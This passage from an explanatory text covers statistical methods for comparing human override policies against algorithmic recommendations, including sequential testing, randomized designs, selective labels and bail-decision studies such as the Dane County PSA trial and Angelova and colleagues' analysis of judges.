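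That gain is three cases out of 45. Even if overrides had fixed three cases and spoiled none, the exact p-value would be 0.25. For the p-value to fall below 0.05, the exact test needs at least six discordant cases, and if there are only six, all must favor the same policy. The developers chose one of the three tied policies, although letting the judge override freely did equally well on the evaluation cases and sent only one message to the wrong kind of fix, compared with five under the chosen policy. The accuracy figures could not settle that choice, so a team in this position should decide beforehand which errors matter most.

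An institution without a second set of cases can correct for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers Holm's method, which tests the p-values from smallest to largest. With *m* comparisons, the smallest has to be below 0.05/*m*, the next below 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on until one fails. The pilot's p-value of 0.035 would fail if the bank had tried even one other zone, because it would have to be below 0.025.

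The correction applies equally to searches for good and bad reviewers. Cho and colleagues compared frequent and infrequent overriders in about 15 subgroups and found one significant difference, among physicians overriding alerts about metformin, a diabetes drug. Infrequent overriders were right in 14 of 26 cases and frequent ones in 11 of 53 (p = 0.005). Holm's method would raise that p-value to about 0.07. The difference is big enough to justify checking it in new data, but a hospital shouldn't yet use it to decide who may override.

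### Looking at the results as they come in

Managers seldom wait until a study is over to look at the results. If they test at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as a result is significant, their chance of a false alarm is about 14%. With ten looks, it is about 19%. One solution is to use a stricter threshold at each look. With five looks, requiring a p-value below about 0.016 each time keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

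Another method lets evaluators check the results after every case. A score starts at 1. Each false override outside the zone multiplies it by 1.5, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.5. The multipliers compare two hypotheses, that precision is 25% and that it is 50%. A false override is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 times as likely at 25% precision as at 50%, and a correct one is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 times as likely. If precision is 50% or higher, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often evaluators check it.

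After 17 false overrides and 6 right ones, the score is 1.5^17 × 0.5^6, or 15.4. The bank would have to continue unless the score had reached 20 earlier in the pilot, even though a single test at the end would have been significant. One more false override would raise the score to 23 and end the study. The bank can check the score throughout the pilot, but it has to wait slightly longer for a result.

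An institution can use the same score to monitor a policy already in force. If it requires a precision of 80% and worries that precision has slipped to 60%, each false override multiplies the score by 0.4/0.2 = 2 and each right one by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. A score of 20 is good evidence that precision has fallen below the requirement. A long run of right overrides can drive the score close to zero and delay a later alarm, so monitors often restart the score at regular intervals. Each restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm.

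### Why old judgments can mislead

The pilot compared the two policies by replaying judgments that reviewers made under one of them. This works only if reviewers would have decided the uncertain cases the same way under the restriction, and they might not. Reviewers with 200 cases instead of 1,000 have more time for each. They also know that the system is unsure of every case they see, which could make them more careful or too eager to override.

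A modest change in how many errors reviewers correct could reverse the result. The restriction produced a net gain of 11 correct answers, with reviewers correcting 24 of the 80 errors inside the zone. If they corrected only 13 under the new rule and made the same number of false overrides, the advantage would disappear. If the extra time let them correct 40, the advantage would more than double.

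In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians missed 42% of needed treatments when the AI withheld its prediction, whereas a replay of their unaided decisions would have predicted 31%. They also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI abstained. The size of this gap may depend on the staff. Withholding bad predictions restored 13 of the 18 percentage points of accuracy that nurse practitioners and physician assistants lost when they saw them, but only 2 of the 10 points that physicians lost. The study was too small to test that difference.

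A replay can predict well. Agarwal and colleagues made accurate forecasts for new fact-checking policies using decisions people had already made with the AI's score on the screen. Replays are least trustworthy when the new rule changes what reviewers see, how many cases they handle or the consequences of an override.

### Randomizing the policy

To find out how reviewers behave under a new rule, an institution has to let them work under it, and it should assign the rule at random. It can randomize by case, reviewer or time period.

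Randomizing cases is the most efficient design, but each reviewer has to switch between rules, and habits from one may carry over to the other. Randomizing reviewers avoids this but needs far more data. If each reviewer handles 500 cases and results for the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.01, the study needs about six times as many cases as it would if cases were randomized. A good compromise is for each office to alternate between the rules in randomly ordered weeks, so that the same reviewers work under both. A week must be long enough for reviewers to adjust to each rule, and the analysis must still account for similar results within an office or week.

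Jabbour and colleagues randomized which clinicians had predictions withheld, and they registered their hypotheses and analysis beforehand. But every clinician judged the first three cases without AI, so the comparison with unaided decisions was not randomized, and practice or fatigue could have affected it. An institution comparing a new rule with no system at all should randomize the no-system condition too.

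A trial that randomizes cases between the rules loses the pairing, because reviewers decide each case under only one rule. To detect the running example's difference in accuracy with 80% power, it needs about 9,500 cases under each rule, whereas a replay needs about 1,400 in total. The institution can reduce the number to about 4,700 under each rule by using the automated prediction, which it still knows for every case. It scores each case as +1 for a right override, −1 for a false one and 0 otherwise, then compares the average scores. These scores vary less than accuracy does because they leave out the system's errors that reviewers didn't change.

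The analysis should count every case under the rule the institution assigned to it, even if the reviewer got around the rule. Some reviewers will ask a colleague to change a locked prediction, or alter an input until the score falls inside the zone. If the analyst removes those cases, the trial measures how the rule would work if everyone followed it, but the institution needs to know how it works with its actual staff.

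## Comparing policies when the decision hides the outcome

The tests so far assume that someone can find out which overrides were right, which is often impossible in bail decisions. If a judge releases a defendant whom the system would have detained, the court later learns whether the defendant missed a hearing or committed a new crime. But if the judge detains a defendant whom the system would have released, nobody learns what that person would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases have a known outcome. Banks have the same problem, since they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

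### Why scoring only the released misleads

Suppose a judge and a system consider the same 1,000 defendants. It is correct to release someone who would not offend and to detain someone who would.

| Judge and system | Defendants | Would offend if released | Does the court see the outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both release | 700 | 70 | Yes |
| Judge releases, system would detain | 100 | 30 | Yes |
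| Judge detains, system would release | 100 | 15 | No |
| Both detain | 100 | 50 | No |

An analyst who scores only the released defendants gets the wrong answer.

| | Released defendants only | All defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | 87.5% | 76.5% |
| System's accuracy | 82.5% | 79.5% |
| Right overrides | 70 | 85 |
| False overrides | 30 | 115 |
| Override precision | 70% | 42.5% |

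Among released defendants, the judge and the system disagree only where the judge was more lenient. Most people do not offend, so these lenient overrides usually turn out to be right. The count omits the judge's harsh overrides, which detained 85 people who would not have offended. McNemar's test would not help, because it would compare 70 right overrides with 30 wrong ones, when the true split is 85 right to 115 wrong.

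More data of the same kind would not help either. If 60 of the 100 harsh overrides had been right instead of 15, the judge would have made 130 right overrides and 70 false ones, but the court's records would be the same. Without further assumptions, we can conclude from the records only that the overrides changed the number of correct decisions by between −60 (if every harsh override was false) and +140 (if every one was right). Statisticians use the term "partial identification" when even unlimited data would narrow an answer only to a range.

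### Randomizing who sees the recommendation

An experiment can recover some of the information missing from the records. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge either releases an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or requires cash bail. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the person's risk from age and criminal history, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the scores and recommendation.

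Two kinds of error are possible. A missed offense is a signature bond for someone who then commits a new crime, and the court can count these. A needless bail is cash bail for someone who would not have committed a crime on a signature bond, and the court cannot count these in either group. But it can work out the difference between the groups. Because the assignment was random, the share of people who would not offend is the same in both, apart from chance. Each of these people either gets a signature bond (a correct release) or gets needless bail, so

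needless bail₁ + correct releases₁ = needless bail₀ + correct releases₀,

where 1 marks the group in which the judge saw the recommendation and 0 the other group. Rearranging gives

needless bail₁ − needless bail₀ = −(correct releases₁ − correct releases₀).

Suppose each group has 1,000 cases. Without recommendations, the judge gives signature bonds to 600 people who do not offend and 150 who do. With recommendations, the figures are 610 and 140. Missed offenses fall by 10, and 10 more harmless people get signature bonds, so 10 fewer get needless bail. The recommendations therefore prevent 20 errors, although nobody knows how many needless bails there are in either group. If needless bail is ℓ times as bad as a missed offense, the change in total harm is the change in missed offenses minus ℓ times the change in the number of harmless people given signature bonds.

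The method assumes that the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if judges told defendants their scores, since knowing a score might change how a defendant behaves. The method also assumes that judges' habits do not carry over from cases with a recommendation to cases without one. If they did, the recommendations would look less influential than they are. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this second assumption more credible.

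Whether a decision is "correct" here depends only on what the person would do on a signature bond. Cash bail for someone who would commit a crime either way therefore counts as correct, even though it does not prevent the crime. Cash bail is not the same as detention, since some people pay it and go home.

### What happened in Dane County

The interim data cover 1,891 cases, about 40% of those enrolled in the trial. The counts below come from a 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

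| | PSA not shown | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge gave a signature bond, PSA recommended cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge required cash bail, PSA recommended a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Disagreement | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Signature bonds | 74.8% | 74.4% |

The judge moved toward the PSA's recommendations in both directions, but accuracy did not improve. The differences in missed offenses, needless bail and total errors were all statistically insignificant, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the estimates as relatively precise. The judge gave signature bonds at almost the same rate in both groups, so the recommendations could have reduced errors only by changing who got those bonds, which they did in some cases, apparently without improving the results.

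People can follow a recommendation for reasons other than believing it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. This fits the idea that recommendations change how risky certain decisions are for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice may expect less blame if that person commits a crime. Greater agreement with a system is therefore poor evidence that people are using it well.

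The trial compared a judge who saw the PSA with one who did not. An override policy also has to be compared with letting the algorithm decide alone, but the trial had no group in which the algorithm did so. When the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge required cash bail, nobody knows which was right. The outcome is also unknown when both chose cash bail, but they were either both right or both wrong, so the missing outcome doesn't affect the comparison.

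The 89 unresolved disagreements in the first group make up 9.4% of its cases. Each could count for the judge or for the PSA, so with this group alone, the difference in error rates could lie anywhere in a range about 19 percentage points wide. In the second group, a judge who had seen the PSA gave signature bonds to some people of the kind who would otherwise have had to post bail, which narrows the range to 15 points or less.

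The bounds show that relying on the PSA alone would have led to substantially more needless bail than the judge's decisions did. The difference in missed offenses was generally not significant. The PSA's total error rate was clearly higher than the judge's for non-white arrestees, but not for arrestees as a whole. The judge is the better choice if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed offense. At lower ratios, the data do not show which is better, and they do not favor the PSA at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

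The same method can evaluate any rule that an analyst can apply to the trial's cases afterward. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, a language model that is now well behind the best ones, the same inputs as the PSA. Like the PSA, it would have imposed more needless bail than the judge. They also searched for cases in which the judge should follow the PSA, and found only those with fairly high risk scores for missing court and committing a new crime, plus a warning of violence. The estimated benefit was only 0.4 percentage points in the worst case.

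### Testing harsh overrides by blocking some of them

A court could use the same design to compare two override rules. In the invented example, the court randomly assigns half of all cases to a rule that forbids judges to detain anyone whom the system would release. Per 1,000 cases, judges who may override the system release 800 people, of whom 100 offend. Judges under the restriction release 900, of whom 115 offend. The restriction leads to 100 more releases and 15 more offenders, so the precision of the harsh overrides is 15%.

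Comparing whole groups is inefficient, because a difference of 15 in 1,000 is about what chance alone produces. The court would learn much more if judges recorded each harsh override and a computer then blocked a random half of them. The court would then see the outcomes of the people whose overrides were blocked, and 50 blocked overrides would give a usable estimate.

A bank can find out how precise its staff's refusals are by approving a random tenth of the applicants whom staff wanted to refuse against the system's advice, though it would lose money on some of these loans. This experiment would be much harder to run in courts, because few would release someone at random after a judge had called that person dangerous.

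### Comparing judges at the same release rate

When researchers can't run an experiment, they may be able to use differences between judges to compare policies. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant and recommended detention for the riskiest 16%. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall. They released 83% of defendants. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

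The court runs day and night and judges rotate through shifts, so people arrested at the same time get a judge almost at random. The defendants a strict judge detains therefore resemble people whom a lenient judge released. Angelova and colleagues use this resemblance in three steps.

1. Take all defendants with risk scores at or below some cutoff. For each judge, find the share of this group that the judge released and the misconduct rate among those released. Fit a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how much misconduct there would be if the court released the whole group.
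2. Repeat this for other cutoffs. The result is the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.
3. Subtract the algorithm's misconduct rate at a judge's own release rate from that judge's actual misconduct rate. A positive difference means that the judge chose whom to release less well than the algorithm would have.

When two policies release the same number of people, we can compare them without deciding how bad each kind of error is. In the invented example, the judge and the system each release 800 people. Of those the judge releases, 100 offend (12.5%), and of those the system releases, 85 would (10.6%). Because the totals match, the judge also jails 15 more people who would not have offended. The system makes fewer errors of both kinds, so it is better regardless of which kind is worse.

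The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, about 15% of the average rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing defendants at random at their usual rate, but this figure is much less certain (95% interval about 42% to 97%). These numbers come from the 2023 working paper. In the abstract of the *Review of Economic Studies* version, Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90% and 10% estimates and again conclude that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

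Defendants whom judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, while the estimated rate if the court had released everyone was 14.7%. These rates imply that only about 9% of detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, though the uncertainty range is zero to about 20%. Releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate among released defendants, as Angelova and colleagues point out. But total misconduct would probably rise, from about 13 to 15 cases per 100 defendants, because more people would be free.

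One of the method's two main weak points is the extrapolation to a release rate of 100%. The extrapolation is fairly short because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Random assignment makes this bound possible. Simple best-case and worst-case bounds that ignore it put the share of judges who did worse anywhere from 0% to 98%.

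The second is the assumption that judges were trying to minimize misconduct. The law in this city allows them to consider only misconduct, but a judge might care mostly about violent crime and not much about missed hearings. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crime, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society (91% of judges did worse). The results might not apply to sentencing, where judges may legitimately pursue several goals.

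### What the better judges knew

Skill at overriding seems fairly stable. When each judge's cases were split into an earlier and a later half, a judge whose predicted misconduct rate, based on the first half, was one point worse than another's was 0.69 points worse in the second. A court with several hundred cases per judge could therefore learn something about which judges should have discretion.

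Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 judges into two groups to see what set the better ones apart. The "high-skill" group contains every judge whose probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so it probably includes some who did worse. As a group, these judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and the others' rate was 3.5 points above it.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar recorded inputs. The researchers then trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from those inputs alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the others did worse than theirs. This suggests that the better judges gained from information the algorithm lacked, while the others were misled by it. The researchers probably overstate the contrast somewhat,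 because they sorted judges by their results in the same cases, and a lucky judge would also appear to have useful private information.

Judges worked from a report that included several facts the algorithm did not use. The weaker judges were less willing than the better ones to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicts misconduct very well. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to the community, which do predict misconduct.

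Weaker judges also reacted more strongly to vivid cases. In the four shifts after a judge heard the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Most of the extra detentions involved people whom the algorithm rated low-risk. The earlier case gave almost no information about the next defendant, so it was not a "broken leg" that would justify departing from the prediction.

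In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on demographic facts such as race, though both differences are close to the limit of statistical significance. The better judges also ordered drug and alcohol conditions and supervision more often, and money bail less often. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, these judges may have been better at choosing conditions of release but no better at predicting who would offend. In that case, a court would want to copy them by changing the conditions it sets, not by letting more judges override the predictions.

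Experience, party, gender and having a law degree did not significantly predict which judges were in the better group. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it, but this was the only significant result among several characteristics tested and could easily be due to chance.

### Why the two studies point in different directions

In Dane County the judge seems to have done better than the algorithm, while in the mid-Atlantic city most judges did worse. Much of the difference probably comes from how each study handles leniency.

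The Dane County study evaluates the PSA at its own cutoff, where it recommended cash bail in 36% of cases. The judge required it in 25%. Suppose that 30 people in a group of 100 would commit a new crime. Giving everyone a signature bond produces 30 errors, and requiring cash bail from everyone produces 70. If the two errors are equally bad, a rule that requires bail for this group looks poor even if it ranks people by risk perfectly. About a quarter of the people in the trial had a new crime on record, so probably few groups had a risk above 50%, and the judge had an advantage because he or she was more lenient.

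Angelova and colleagues removed that advantage by matching release rates. They gave the algorithm a different cutoff for each judge, so a judge could beat it only by making better choices about whom to release. It is quite possible that the PSA ranks people better than the Dane County judge does but has too strict a cutoff. In that case, the county should change the cutoff before deciding whether judges may override the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues could test this by using the same bounds to evaluate a more lenient version of the PSA on the trial's cases.

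The number of judges matters too. One judge decided both groups of cases in Dane County, while the other study covers 62 judges whose misconduct rates varied widely even at similar release rates. If one judge in ten beats the algorithm, the judge in a single-judge study may happen to be one of them. The algorithms also differ. The mid-Atlantic city developed its own, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times, which may have made it harder to beat.

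Finally, the baseline is the judge's unaided decisions in Dane County but the algorithm's choices in the city, so both headline results could be true of the same court. The city study can't show whether its judges would have done even worse without the algorithm, because they always had it.

A court setting an override rule should therefore make both kinds of comparison. Comparing at equal release rates shows whether its judges add information, while comparing at the actual cutoffs, with explicit weights for each type of error, shows which arrangement does less harm. If the judges do better only in the second comparison, the court can get most of the benefit by moving the algorithm's cutoff.

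### Bounds from ordinary records

An institution often has only its past decisions as evidence. The people who made them knew facts that weren't recorded, some of which also affected the outcomes. Because of this unmeasured confounding, the cases with known outcomes may differ from the rest in ways nobody can check. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) shows how to get the narrowest range for the difference in predictive performance between an existing policy and a proposed one that would use only recorded information.

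Guerdan and colleagues bound the difference between two policies directly, so cases on which the policies agree cancel. In the invented example, this gives the range found earlier for the effect of the judge's overrides, −60 to +140 correct decisions. Bounding each policy's accuracy separately and then subtracting gives a range twice as wide. The judge made between 700 and 900 correct decisions and the system would have made between 660 and 860, so the difference could be anywhere from −160 to +240. This wider range includes impossible combinations, because the 100 people whom both would detain can count as harmless in the judge's score and dangerous in the system's.

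The method makes two basic assumptions. First, a person's recorded outcome must be the one that would follow from the decision made in their case, regardless of what happened in other cases. Second, every kind of case must have had some chance of either decision. If the law required judges to detain everyone charged with murder, for example, there would be no records of how such defendants behave when released.

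These assumptions alone usually leave a range too wide to be useful, so the analyst also has to limit how risky the unseen cases could be, for example by assuming that people with hidden outcomes are between 1/Λ and Λ times as likely to offend as similar people with known outcomes. In the example, 10% of the released defendants whom the system would also release went on to offend. With Λ = 2, between 5 and 20 of the 100 harsh overrides were right, and the overrides reduced the number of correct decisions by between 20 and 50 overall, so the system is clearly better. With Λ = 3, as many as 30 could have been right, and the judge might have done as well as the system.

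Any particular value of Λ is hard to justify here, because a low value assumes that the judge had little private information, which is what is in dispute. It is more useful to calculate how large Λ must be for the judge's overrides to match the system. The people singled out for detention would have to be at least three times as likely to offend as similar people whom the judge released. A court can then ask whether its judges know enough to distinguish between people that well.

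Random assignment to decision-makers gives a firmer limit. Suppose the court assigns similar defendants to a more lenient judge. Of those the system would release, this judge releases 98%, and 10% of the whole group are released and offend. The remaining 2% might all have offended if released, or none of them might have, so the group's true rate is between 10% and 12%. At that rate, 80 to 96 of the first judge's 800 such defendants would offend. The court saw 70 of them do so, which leaves 10 to 26 among the 100 harsh overrides. The overrides must therefore have reduced the number of correct decisions by between 8 and 40, so the system is better, and this time the conclusion doesn't depend on a guess about the judge's private information. These figures ignore sampling error, which would widen the range.

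Guerdan and colleagues also allow a weaker alternative for institutions that do not assign cases at random. It uses a proxy, a recorded variable that is related to the hidden information but has no effect of its own on the outcome. Analysts can rarely verify that a proxy meets this condition.

Guerdan and colleagues compared two ways of enrolling patients in a program for people at high risk of illness. Under the existing policy, doctors decided with the help of a risk score. Under the proposed policy, enrollment would depend on the score alone. They used about 48,000 synthetic records that preserve the averages and correlations of real ones. The records did not identify the doctors, so they assumed a limit on the hidden risk. Under that assumption, patients rejected under the score-only policy would be less likely to be actually low-risk than those rejected by doctors. The direct bounds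 supported this for every group except white patients under 65, whereas subtracting separate bounds supported it only for patients aged 65 and over. Because the data are synthetic, they do not treat this result as an evaluation of the real program.

Bounding the difference directly gives no advantage when the measure is the misconduct rate among released defendants, as in the mid-Atlantic study, because that rate already excludes people whom both policies would detain. In the researchers' simulations, the narrower range also missed the true difference more often than the wider one did when samples were small, so an institution with few cases should add a margin for sampling error before relying on the narrower range.
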